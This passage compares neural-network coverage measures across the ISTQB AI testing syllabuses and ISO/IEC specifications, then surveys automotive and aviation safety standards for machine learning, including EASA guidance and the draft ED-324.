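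The board replaced this syllabus on 17 April 2026. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, chose a different set of measures:

| Measure | ISO/IEC, 2020 | ISTQB, 2021 | Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-change and value-change coverage of single neurons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sign-sign coverage | Yes | Yes | No |
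| k-multisection coverage | No | No | Yes |
| Boundary coverage | No | No | Yes |

The new syllabus doesn't mention the MC/DC-style criteria. Its definition of boundary coverage also differs from the one in *DeepGauge*. The syllabus counts a neuron as fully covered if its output goes beyond either end of its training range, whereas Ma and colleagues count the two ends separately. The neuron that output 12 in the earlier example would therefore score 100 per cent instead of 50. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest using coverage gaps to design further tests, but caution that structural coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network will handle real-world variation. They also note that few commercial tools support these measures.

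Both syllabuses describe what a tester should know for an exam, and neither specifies a coverage level for a product. The two will overlap for a while, since iSQI's *ISTQB® Certified Tester* page lists the old exam as available in English until 21 April 2027.

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025) is a Technical Specification that requires testers, among other things, to follow the general ISO/IEC/IEEE standard for test processes. It places structure-based techniques mainly in unit testing, where they address the code beneath the model "rather than the model as a whole". Data quality and the trained model's behaviour are tested at their own levels, and a separate clause deals with specialist coverage measures.

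This division of work makes sense for a network in an aircraft. The program that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results is ordinary software, so code coverage is still useful for checking it for bugs, such as a loop that skips the last neuron.

The automotive functional safety standard ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC for software at its strictest safety level. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on ISO 26262 and covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard.

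The aviation industry has strong reasons to settle the question. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives examples of what the industry wants from machine learning, including perception in poor visibility, which is difficult to achieve with conventional engineering. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has issued non-binding guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

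EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, meant to respond to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

The planned industry standard is ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE has worked on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has passed, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with the group's next meeting on 7 December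 2026.
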